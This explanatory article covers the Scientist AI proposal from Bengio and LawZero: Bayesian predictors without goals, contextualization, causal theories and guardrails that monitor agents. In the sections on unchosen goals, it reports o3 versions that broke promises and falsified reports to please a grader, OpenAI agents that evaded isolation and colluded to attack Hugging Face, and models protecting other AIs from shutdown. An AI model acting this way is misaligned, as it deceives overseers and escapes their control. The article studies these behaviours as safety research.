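# Scientist AI: non-agentic AI that models the world and estimates probabilities

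## What a Scientist AI is meant to be, and the research it came from

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain data and estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, leads the work. Since June 2025 he has done so through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal, where he is based. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to finish a task. Bengio and his co-authors fear that people could lose control of very capable agents, and they think much of what people hope to get from advanced AI, especially new science, does not require agents.

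Suppose the maker of a new drug for a lung disease asks an AI agent to get it approved. The agent can design trials, choose which outcomes to measure, draft the submission and write to the regulator, and it succeeds if the drug is approved. If the trial data are poor, hiding them is one way to succeed. Suppose the maker instead asks a different system only how probable it is that the drug works. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists almost exactly this question among those its system is meant to answer. The system gives a probability, say 35 percent, and people still have to decide whether to pay for another trial. The answer may still affect the world, for example by moving the maker's share price, but nothing in the system's training has favoured a high probability over a low one, or a rise in the price over a fall.

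### Agents, training and probability

In this literature, an agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A goal is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, which rises with intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

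These systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, scores the output with a formula and adjusts the numbers to improve the score. What the network learns depends heavily on what the formula scores. Developers train today's language models first to continue human text, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an answer or an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Bengio and colleagues see a danger in both steps. A network that imitates human text may pick up the drives and agendas of the people who wrote it, and a network that learns from reward may find ways of collecting it that nobody intended.

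Scientist AI would replace both aims with one from probability theory. Each candidate theory gets a *prior* probability before any data is seen. This is multiplied by the theory's *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed data would be if the theory were true. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory in light of the data. For example, one in ten drugs of a certain type might work, and a trial might come out positive 80 percent of the time for a drug that works and 5 percent of the time for one that doesn't. After a positive trial, the products are 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for the theory that the drug works and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the theory that it doesn't. The posterior probability that the drug works is therefore 0.08 / 0.125, or 64 percent, up from 10 percent before the trial. A Scientist AI would aim to do the same with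 a vast number of theories at once, giving shorter theories a higher prior.

The theories are meant to be *causal models*, which link each variable to its direct causes. Hospital records might show that patients on a drug die more often than others simply because doctors give it to the sickest. A model of the correlations alone will predict a higher risk of death for patients prescribed the drug. A causal model in which severity of illness affects both prescription and death can also predict what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an *intervention*, as in a randomised trial. The proposal relies heavily on causal models because whether an action would cause harm is also a question about the effect of an intervention.

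### The parts of the system

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a pipeline that begins by rewriting the training data, a step called contextualization. If a drug's maker announces that the drug halves flare-ups, the rewritten data record that the maker said so, with the date and place of publication, rather than stating "the drug halves flare-ups". That record is true even if the claim is false. The pipeline reserves plain statements, or factual syntax, for measurements, executed computations and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The paper sets requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. This leaves a sizeable piece of engineering undone, because the rest of the design depends on sorting statements correctly.

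A network called the Predictor then learns from the rewritten data. It takes a statement and some context, for instance "the drug reduces flare-ups in adults" and the results of an early trial, and outputs a probability. Its answer Q(*y* | *x*) approximates P(*y* | *x*, data), the posterior probability of statement *y* in context *x*. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that only the prior, the data and the limits of the network shape its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because thin or misleading data will give a poor posterior and limited computing power will give a poor approximation to it. No training signal depends on what people did after reading an answer, and this property is called consequence invariance. The Predictor also carries no memory from one question to the next.

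When a question is too hard for a single pass through a network, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. For a question about whether a drug works, these might be that the drug reaches the lungs in sufficient concentration, or that too many patients dropped out of the trial for its result to mean much. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several such lines of argument. The same method applies to mathematical conjectures, where a good sketch of a proof can justify far more confidence than a first impression. The user can also ask to see the intermediate statements.

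The scaffold surrounds all this. It is ordinary code that people can read, and it calls the Predictor and controls what leaves the system. Before an answer goes out, or before another AI system carries out an action, the scaffold can use the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the estimated probability of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability by more than a set threshold. Any planning or acting the system needs is supposed to happen in this code, not inside the network.

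In May 2026, Bengio told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI could use the same type of network as ordinary language models. He said only the training objective and the treatment of the data would change, so improvements in ordinary models would carry over. He expected the cost to be similar, though nobody has yet tested this at scale.

Bengio and colleagues named three uses for the system in their 2025 proposal. Scientists would use it to weigh hypotheses and plan experiments. It would serve as a guardrail on agents built by others, for example by blocking the drug maker's agent before it sent the regulator a doctored dataset. It would also help researchers build more capable AI, including superintelligent systems, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. The guardrail comes first in their timetable because a team could make a rough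 one by fine-tuning an existing language model. That model would already have learned by imitation and reinforcement, so the early guardrail would offer weaker assurances than a Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio and colleagues accept the weaker assurances because they do not know how much time they have.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the research behind Scientist AI predates Bengio's interest in safety. The proposal relies on deep learning, the field for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Exact Bayesian calculation over all plausible theories is infeasible for any realistic problem, but large neural networks offer a way to approximate it. In 2003 Bengio and three co-authors published an influential neural language model that learned by predicting the next word, though he now considers predicting human text an unsafe foundation for a powerful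 system.

In 2017 Bengio published a short theoretical paper, *The Consciousness Prior*. It starts from the observation that a person can attend to only a few of the things the brain is processing at any time, and can usually put those few into a sentence. Bengio proposed building a matching assumption into machine learning, that high-level knowledge comes in small pieces, each connecting only a few variables. The use of short natural-language statements in an Explainer's arguments seems to come from this idea.

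Bernhard Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues then turned to causality in their 2021 paper *Toward Causal Representation Learning*. Raw data are not already sorted into variables such as "dose" and "severity", so a network would have to discover the variables as well as the causal links between them. The researchers hoped this would make models more robust. When circumstances change, usually only a few causal mechanisms change with them, so a model divided into those mechanisms would need correcting in only a few places. The Scientist AI proposal takes from this work its idea of what a theory is and the hope that such theories will hold up in situations unlike the training data.

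Considering many theories at once required another tool, generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. These networks sample objects with probability proportional to a score, and an early use was proposing varied candidate molecules. If the objects are theories and the score is prior times likelihood, the network samples theories in proportion to their posterior probability instead of settling on one. Tristan Deleu, Yoshua Bengio and others did this in 2022 for graphs showing which variables depend directly on which, a task known as Bayesian structure learning. Of all the earlier work, theirs comes closest to a working part of the proposed system, though it is still far from the whole. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories within one domain that were short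 enough for a network much smaller than the leading language models to write out. Whether the methods scale to theories about the world in general remains an open question.

Bengio turned to safety after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, published by the outlet Transformer, he wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT made that position too uncomfortable to hold. By May 2023 he had outlined an alternative in *AI Scientists*, a post on his website. He described one network that generates theories and another that learns from it to answer questions, and suggested rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

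### From an outline to a formal argument

The first of the main papers, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, August 2024), developed the threshold idea mathematically. It addresses how to bound the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Bengio and colleagues picture a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, though nobody knows who. A majority vote fails if the others outvote that member. Relying on the most pessimistic member never understates the risk, but it lets one member with an implausible theory block every action. The paper's bounds therefore weigh each pessimistic theory by its plausibility given the data. They hold only with some probability, and only if the correct theory had a nonzero prior.

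The February 2025 proposal contains no equations. It added a long argument against building generalist agents, the three uses, a research plan with short-term and long-term stages, and a breakdown of agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. It also claimed that more computing power should make the system safer by bringing it closer to the one correct answer to each question. This claim sets the approach apart from ordinary training.

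The 2025 proposal had already distinguished "someone wrote X" from "X is true". In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues published an overview, a short text for general readers written at LawZero, that made contextualization and consequence invariance the two central ingredients of the design. The formal safety argument, in a version dated 14 July 2026, then defined these properties mathematically and gave two linked arguments that the Predictor's answers would be accurate and that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Its main theorem caps the probability of a dangerous outcome of training at the share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores on the training objective, multiplied by the factor by which training might inflate that share. The theorem does not show that either quantity is small, so the paper relies on separate arguments for that. It does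 not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Readers who go to the originals will find the same two components under a new pair of names each time.

| Text | Component that proposes theories | Component that gives probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2023 | AI Scientist | AI Agent |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2025 | world model | inference machine |
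| Fornasiere and colleagues, March 2026 | generator | estimator |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Explainer | Predictor |

The parts correspond only roughly across the versions, and the part trusted for safety has changed. In 2023 Bengio considered the theory generator the safest kind of AI and warned that the question-answerer could direct actions in the world, hence its name. Under the 2025 proposal, both parts were to follow Bayesian rules. By March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues accepted that the generator could produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator judged them. The safety case therefore now rests on the component that gives the probabilities.

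In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he had put too much emphasis on the absence of agency when presenting the idea. The non-agentic Predictor is now a first stage, after which he wants to build an agent on the same principles. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes a version of the same guarantees would apply to the agent.

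As of early December 2026, no complete Scientist AI exists. LawZero's research page lists papers but no working system, and the experiment it describes tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate "core components" of the design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from a Canadian outlet dated 10 November, reports the latest public target, which is to demonstrate LawZero's first working products in 2027. Bengio expects the early versions to be rough, and told 80,000 Hours that they will probably not meet all the conditions his mathematics requires. LawZero may therefore have to rely mostly on ordinary testing, rather than the theorem, to justify trust in the first guardrail it shows in public.

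## Why prediction without goals might be safer than agency

The argument for building a Scientist AI, rather than a better-behaved agent, has four premises.

1. The gravest risks of losing control of AI need intelligence, goals and affordances together.
2. Present training methods give systems goals that nobody chose, by imitating people and by rewarding outcomes.
3. Understanding is separable from preference, as in the laws of physics, which predict without preferring anything.
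4. A system with understanding alone is useful enough to be worth building.

If all four claims hold, developers could build increasingly intelligent AI without goals and lose little of what people want from AI. Support for the claims is uneven. The evidence that training produces goals developers didn't choose became much stronger during 2026, but the claim that a system can understand the world without having preferences still rests mostly on argument.

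### The three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency. They describe goal-directedness more precisely as breaking a symmetry, because a goal-directed system prefers one of two otherwise equal outcomes. They define intelligence as gaining and using knowledge efficiently, through learning, memory and reasoning. Most of their examples illustrate a single pillar, but it helps to check each example against all three.

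| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing scale | Displays a weight | None | Almost none |
| Chess engine | Moves pieces on a board | Prefers winning to losing | High, within chess |
| Ordinary classifier | Reports a probability | None | Narrow |
| Classifier that counts one class double | Reports a probability | Favours one class | Narrow |
| Language model trained only to predict text | Reports probabilities for the next word | None, as a predictor of its training text | Broad |
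| Language model after reinforcement learning, with internet access | Sends emails, queries databases, runs code | Comes from training and instructions | Broad |

Suppose a network estimates from photographs the probability that a skin lesion is cancerous, and 10 percent of lesions with a certain look are cancerous. Under the usual objective, log likelihood, the network scores best by answering 10 percent. If the developer counts every cancerous example twice, the best-scoring answer rises to about 18 percent. The general formula is *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*) for a true frequency *p* and a weight *w*, which here gives 0.2 / 1.1. The developer may have good reason to fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm, but the estimate now combines that fear with the evidence, and a doctor cannot separate the two. On the Scientist AI plan, the estimate would stay at 10 percent and the caution would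 go into the scaffold, for instance as a rule that refers every patient above 5 percent to a specialist. The example also shows how broad the definition is, since it covers a harmless classifier that overstates cancer risk and does no planning.

The two language models differ less than they appear to in the table. A pure text predictor only assigns probabilities to possible next words. But if a few lines of code repeatedly draw a word from those probabilities and add it to the text, the result resembles what a person would write, and people write with goals. A prompt that casts the model as a drug company lobbyist is enough to give it a goal.

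When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their 2025 proposal on an online forum, a commenter objected that they drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A network that had only learned to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". Another participant, who declined to speak for Bengio, replied that the training matters more than the label. In this view, a dangerous agent becomes more likely as the training signal depends more on outcomes, over longer periods, and with more of the world between the system and the result. Training on a company's share price over several years would be an extreme case. Reinforcement learning for today's language models is much less extreme, and scoring a system directly on its answers is less extreme still. This test is more practical than the definition because developers know what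 their training formula scores, but can't easily establish what a finished network prefers. The participant also allowed for an exception that fits the chess classifier: a network that learns from a strong agent's outputs may pick up that agent's aims, even if it was never scored on outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) claim that removing one pillar of agency would deal with "most categories" of loss-of-control risk. They restrict two, affordances and goals, because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin for error. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained why goals are the main target. An AI system might kill somebody through a single mistake, but wiping out humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, and so some persistent aim. He doubted that anyone would halt the growth of capability, so he saw intention as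 the thing scientists could change. Affordances are also hard to remove completely, since even a system sealed inside one computer can influence the people who read its answers.

Bengio added that every loss-of-control scenario involves a goal-seeking system. This is true partly by definition, because losing control *to* a system implies that the system is pursuing something. The premise is therefore fairly hard to dispute, but it leaves out people who use a goalless system to do harm and people who trust a wrong answer.

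### Goals that nobody chose

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio argues that neither stage of current training lets developers reliably build agents with good goals. A model trained to imitate text picks up the goals of the people who wrote it, and after reinforcement learning it continues to behave as if it were still being rewarded. Some of those rewards depend only on the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or mislead. Models also acquire instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining control over their surroundings, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument assumes nothing about consciousness.

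The best controlled evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, even when that conflicts with what its developer intends. Normally nobody can tell, because graders mostly reward the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version, each copy on a different large set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers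 then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The drop to 9 percent is the more informative result, because the late version broke its promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents. The rate fell even though the documents that said the grader rewards honesty also said the developer's leadership wanted the job done. The gap also widened in a second test, in which finishing the task meant falsifying a report.

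Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is right. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model's choices grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. Among the four main sets, the rise was clear on two and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why. The percentages come from intermediate versions of one model and are weak evidence of how often a released product would lie. They matter here because the unintended goal grew during the same training that developers use to make models more capable.

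In July 2026, a similar tendency appeared outside a planned experiment, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had asked them to do this, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of bounds.

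An incident has no control group, so it cannot show which part of training was responsible. A simple account based on reward does not easily explain why some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. That inclination might come from imitating people or from being rewarded for cooperation. Some of the agents that volunteered also believed they had little left to lose.

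Bengio considers imitation of humans an important source of goals that developers didn't choose. He told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He argued that reward explains this poorly because protecting another system brings a model no obvious reward, whereas humans often protect their own kind. But in his September post, he notes that cooperation also makes sense for reward-seeking agents whose goals overlap. There is strong evidence that rewarding outcomes produces unchosen goals. For imitation, there is a plausible mechanism and some suggestive behaviour, but no result as clear as the o3 experiment.

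### Understanding without preference

Fornasiere and colleagues argue from physics that understanding does not require preferences. The laws of physics predict a system's next state from its present one, and an apple falls the same way whether the person under the tree is good or bad. So a description of the world can be highly accurate without favouring any outcome. This does not establish that training can produce a large neural network with the same indifference. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, which is not how anyone found the law of gravity, and a network produced this way might acquire goals even if its training target has none.

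The separation of prediction from goals is hardest to believe in when the Predictor has to model an agent. Suppose an executive at a drug company is hiding a failed trial, and an investigator asks the Predictor how likely the executive is to claim that the records were lost. A good answer requires a detailed model of the executive, including what they want, what they think the regulator knows and which lies they expect to work. But the executive chooses words for their effect on the regulator, while the Predictor's answer is supposed to depend only on the evidence. It should give the same probability to an investigator who wants to expose the fraud and to an accomplice who wants to hide it. Bengio compares the two to an actor, who imitates a person, and a psychologist, who tries to explain the person's behavior.

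Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the system's posterior may include theories in which a malicious agent lies behind the data without the system becoming such an agent, because fitting theories to data gives it no objective concerning its own answers. If such a theory became more probable, the estimate of harm would rise and the guardrail would withhold more. The commenter on the forum suggested that knowledge of agents might still "jump the gap", because a model that has learned to predict deceivers could, by analogy, treat itself as one. The commenter offered no evidence, but language models give some reason for concern, since they turn predictions of human text into human-like behaviour with very little help. The proposed defence is contextualization, so that a continuation of somebody's text never counts as the system's own answer.

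Earlier research bears on whether prediction can be separated from agency, but doesn't settle it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Margaret Li and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that the tuned models had become worse at predicting ordinary documents. The paper suggests that a model that writes long, coherent answers works from an implicit plan, and so predicts other texts as if they followed such plans too. The models it tested are now long out of date. The result is also about how learning to act can harm prediction, and doesn't show that a good predictor has no goals.

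*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 paper by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a way to measure whether a system behaves as if it had a particular goal. MacDermott also co-authored the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. The score reflects how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it maximises a given quantity than by guessing at random, and it is zero for any quantity the system cannot affect. An accurate forecaster would presumably score high for "maximises the accuracy of its forecasts" and should score low for "gets the drug approved". The premise that a Predictor has no goals can therefore be made more precise. It may well behave as if it had a goal for its own answers, so long as it has none for the world those answers describe. In practice, the measure can miss a hidden goal because someone has to think of the right quantity to test.

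The third result comes from *General agents contain world models* (2025), in which Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof extracts this model from the agent's choices. The agent chooses between betting that an action will succeed at most *k* times in *n* attempts and betting that it will succeed more often. As *k* varies, the point at which the agent switches bets reveals the action's probability of success. The estimate becomes more precise as *n* grows.

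The theorem that every general agent has a world model doesn't imply that every world model contains an agent. Its proof starts with an agent, because it works by observing which bets the agent takes. A table listing the probability of each result of each action is a complete world model of a small environment, but it takes no bets. To turn the table into an agent, someone has to add a goal and a procedure for choosing actions, which is easy once the table is accurate. The theorem therefore allows for understanding without goals, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it or that people will leave it without goals.

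### Whether usefulness brings goals back

A system without goals still has to be useful, and the easiest use to justify is as a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Predicting whether an agent's action would hurt people requires knowledge of the world but not goals. Bengio compares the monitor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even if the prisoner is. This is a reason to avoid using one powerful agent to watch another. It is much less certain that goalless systems could also keep pace with agents in scientific research.

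One critic argued on a forum that a non-agentic system becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. A defender of the distinction replied that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so if people plan to respond differently, it changes its outputs to get the same result. A system that chooses answers for their truth would give the same 35 percent estimate for a drug whatever the drug's maker planned to do next. The defender excluded self-fulfilling forecasts from this argument, and conceded that code that keeps feeding results back to the system could turn it into a dangerous agent.

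A deeper objection is that good prediction requires choices. A forecaster with limited time has to decide which documents to read, which calculation to run and which experiment would answer the question. Those choices serve a goal, and a system that makes them well has in effect learned to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competitive systems may need to gather information, ask targeted questions and use tools, often through loops that resemble planning. They also acknowledge the worry that accuracy could work like any other persistent goal and make resources and continued operation useful to the system.

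They reply by separating the part of the system that acts from the part that has to give honest predictions. The scaffold, or a person, decides what to look up, and the Predictor only evaluates the results. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on layered safety controls, gives the example of a software patch. The scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes to deploy the patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The Predictor does not seek more information itself. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all the data equally well, it averages over them, whereas a human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them.

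This answers the objection as long as people or readable code make the choices. But Bengio and colleagues also allow a learned component to select tools, provided its training defines success as a better fit to the Predictor's objective and never as an effect on the world. That component is a network that nobody can read like code, and it learns to choose actions for their results, even if the only result that counts is a better estimate. Searching a database of trials might improve an estimate, but so might emailing the doctors who ran them or obtaining access to patients' records. Once such a component chooses the tools, safety depends heavily on which tools the scaffold makes available.

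## A probability distribution over theories as the main output

Evidence usually fits more than one theory. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that ordinary training handles this badly. If two explanations fit the training data equally well, a network gets the same score under the usual objectives whether it puts all its probability on one or divides it between them. It might then rate an action as safe only because training happened to settle on the explanation under which the action is harmless. Planning makes this worse, because a search for the best plan within a single learned model tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. A Scientist AI is supposed to keep every plausible theory and weight each by its posterior probability.

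### Averaging over theories

For a theory *T* and data *D*, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over theories:

P(*T* | *D*) = P(*T*) P(*D* | *T*) / Σ P(*T*′) P(*D* | *T*′)

Here P(*T*) is the prior, P(*D* | *T*) is the likelihood, and the sum runs over all the theories. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the *posterior predictive*. For an answer *y* to a question *x*, it is

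P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) P(*y* | *x*, *T*)

Suppose a factory's engineers have two theories about why a type of valve fails. Under theory A, valves fail only when hot, apart from a 1 percent chance of a stray fault. Under theory B, they fail with age. The engineers want to know how likely an old, cool valve is to fail.

| | Theory A (heat) | Theory B (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
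| Likelihood of the maintenance records | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Posterior | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an old, cool valve fails | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The posterior predictive is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.304. Engineers who trusted theory A alone would put the risk at 1 percent, about one-thirtieth of that. If a failure cost 20 times as much as replacing the valve in advance, they would leave the valve in place when they should replace it. Engineers who trusted theory B alone would make the opposite mistake if a failure cost only 2.5 times as much as a replacement, because a 50 percent risk would justify replacing the valve but a 30 percent risk would not.

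When the theories disagree, a single test can change the forecast a lot. If the next old, cool valve fails, the posterior of theory A drops to about 0.01 and the forecast for the valve after it rises to 0.49. If the valve survives, the posterior of theory A rises to 0.57 and the forecast falls to 0.22. If both theories had given a risk of 0.304, the forecast would have started at the same number, but testing another valve would not have helped the engineers choose between them. The distribution over theories therefore contains information that is lost when their predictions are averaged.

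Bengio and colleagues want to treat instructions the same way. A safety rule written in ordinary language can have several readings, and the system would give each a probability. If an action breaks the rule under one plausible reading, the system would raise its estimate of the action's harm, even if the other readings allow it.

### From statements to a posterior

The valve theories cover one kind of event. To cover anything people might ask about, Bengio and colleagues built their 2026 formalism from statements that are either true or false. Each statement about a definite property of the world has a variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses one such statement, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", as a sample query, with a probability of 0.05 as the answer. "Hello!" has no variable because it is neither true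 nor false, but the statement that a named person said "Hello!" has one. Statements that mean the same thing should all get the same probability, whereas a language model divides its probability among "the valve failed", "the valve broke" and every other wording of the same event.

A theory is a causal model written as a computer program. There are far too many variables to list an equation for each, so the program takes the name of a variable and returns its direct causes and a rule that sets its value from those causes and random noise. For "valve 12 fails in March", theory B would return the valve's age and a rule that makes failure more likely as age increases. Each program is also a true-or-false variable, which is true only if all the program's equations hold. Several programs can be true at once, because different code can describe the same mechanisms.

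The prior, P₀, gives every such program a nonzero probability that falls exponentially with the program's length. If each extra bit halves the prior, the 0.8 and 0.2 in the valve example mean that theory A is two bits shorter than theory B.

The dataset, Dₙ, is a fixed sequence of *n* statements that somebody has observed to be true. The formalism also includes variables for which statement was selected at each step, so that the calculation can take account of how people gathered the data. Conditioning the prior on this dataset gives the training target:

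Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ)

The dot stands for any statement. Anything people observe after the system's release can only go into a later, larger dataset, which they would use for a new training run.

### The truth, the ideal posterior and the trained network

Bengio and colleagues write P∗ for the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Pₙ is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the prior and the data, and Q is what the trained Predictor outputs. If theory B is correct, P∗ for the old, cool valve is 0.5 and Pₙ is 0.304, while an imperfectly trained Predictor might output a Q of 0.27.

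More computing power can move Q from 0.27 towards Pₙ, which is 0.304, but only more data can move Pₙ itself towards 0.5. The 2025 claim that computing power makes the system safer therefore applies only to the gap between Q and Pₙ. The 2026 safety theorem has the same limit, because it measures a Predictor's danger by the harm Pₙ forecasts. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a real dataset would contain enough information about the hazards that matter.

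The gap between Q and Pₙ is also hard to check, because nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for a realistic problem. Bengio and colleagues expect that Q's probabilities will never be fully consistent. For example, Q might give a valve a 27 percent chance of failing and a 70 percent chance of not failing.

### Two architectures

The 2025 design used one neural network, the world model, to propose theories and another, the inference machine, to answer questions. The world model would sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and simulations based on those theories would supply training examples for the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compared this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. Playing well takes a large neural network, but that network can train on any number of games generated from the rules. They argued that identifying a good theory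 of the world should likewise take much less real data than learning directly how to answer every question about it. The separation was incomplete, however, because scoring a theory requires the likelihood of the data under it, and for large theories the system might need the inference machine to estimate that.

In the 2026 design, the Predictor learns directly from the contextualized data, and no component has to write out a complete theory. The theories define the target Pₙ, and the network stores whatever it has learned about them in its weights. LawZero describes the Predictor as a "queryable" network of theories. The Explainer expresses parts of those theories as short statements, sometimes with causal links between them. Users would therefore see the distribution over theories mostly through its effect on particular answers.

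For a hard question, the system averages over the Explainer's statements instead of giving the Predictor's direct answer. For the valve, the Explainer might propose "age has weakened the seal". The Predictor gives this a probability, the system draws true or false accordingly, and the Predictor then answers the original question with that result as context. After *K* draws, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the averaged answer is

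(1/*K*) Σ Q(*y* | *x*, *z*ᵢ)

Suppose a statement has probability 0.6, and the Predictor's answer is 0.5 when the statement is true and 0.01 when it is false. The exact average is 0.304, which ten draws would give if the statement were true in six of them. If it were true in seven, they would give 0.353, so a small number of draws can leave a noticeable error.

If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the choice of statements would make no difference in the long run. Averaging over whether today is Tuesday, for example, would return the direct answer, and an Explainer that chose statements to serve a goal could waste computing power but not change the result. A real Predictor will not be perfectly consistent, so good statements can improve on its direct answer, but misleading ones might distort it. Fornasiere and colleagues' claim that the Explainer needs less trust than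 the Predictor therefore holds only to the extent that the Predictor's probabilities are consistent.

In robotics and engineering, "world model" often means something closer to a physics simulator. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, noted that the 2025 proposal did not define the scope of its world model, and argued that any such model must cover people and society, since AI can do harm through them too. The 2026 formalism settles this in principle because it treats a statement about somebody's intentions as a variable like any other, though its truth can only be inferred. Worden also wants world models built as conventional software or symbolic AI because, in Worden's view, nobody can form a workable theory of how billions of connection weights will handle an untested input. The 2026 design instead leaves most of the theory inside a neural network.

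### When no theory is correct

The formal argument assumes that at least one theory in the class is correct, a condition called *realizability*. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues showed that under this condition, the true theory's posterior probability can converge to one as data accumulate. Their result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the theories are distinct and form a countable list, and that the true theory has a nonzero prior.

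Observations of a changing world are not independent draws, so the guarantee is much weaker. For any small number δ, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. If theory B, with its prior of 0.2, were true, then taking δ = 0.05 would give its posterior at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 0.01. The true theory is therefore likely to keep some probability, but it may never become the most probable theory.

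Bengio and colleagues defend the realizability assumption by pointing out that theories can be programs of any length, so the class includes every known scientific model. That makes the assumption plausible for the ideal posterior, but less so for a system anyone could run. As they explain in their 2025 proposal, calculating the behaviour of a large molecule from quantum physics takes too long, so an AI with limited computing power would favour the approximations of chemistry, and those of biology for even larger physical systems. These approximations are useful but not exactly true, so in practice the AI would often be averaging over theories that are all somewhat wrong.

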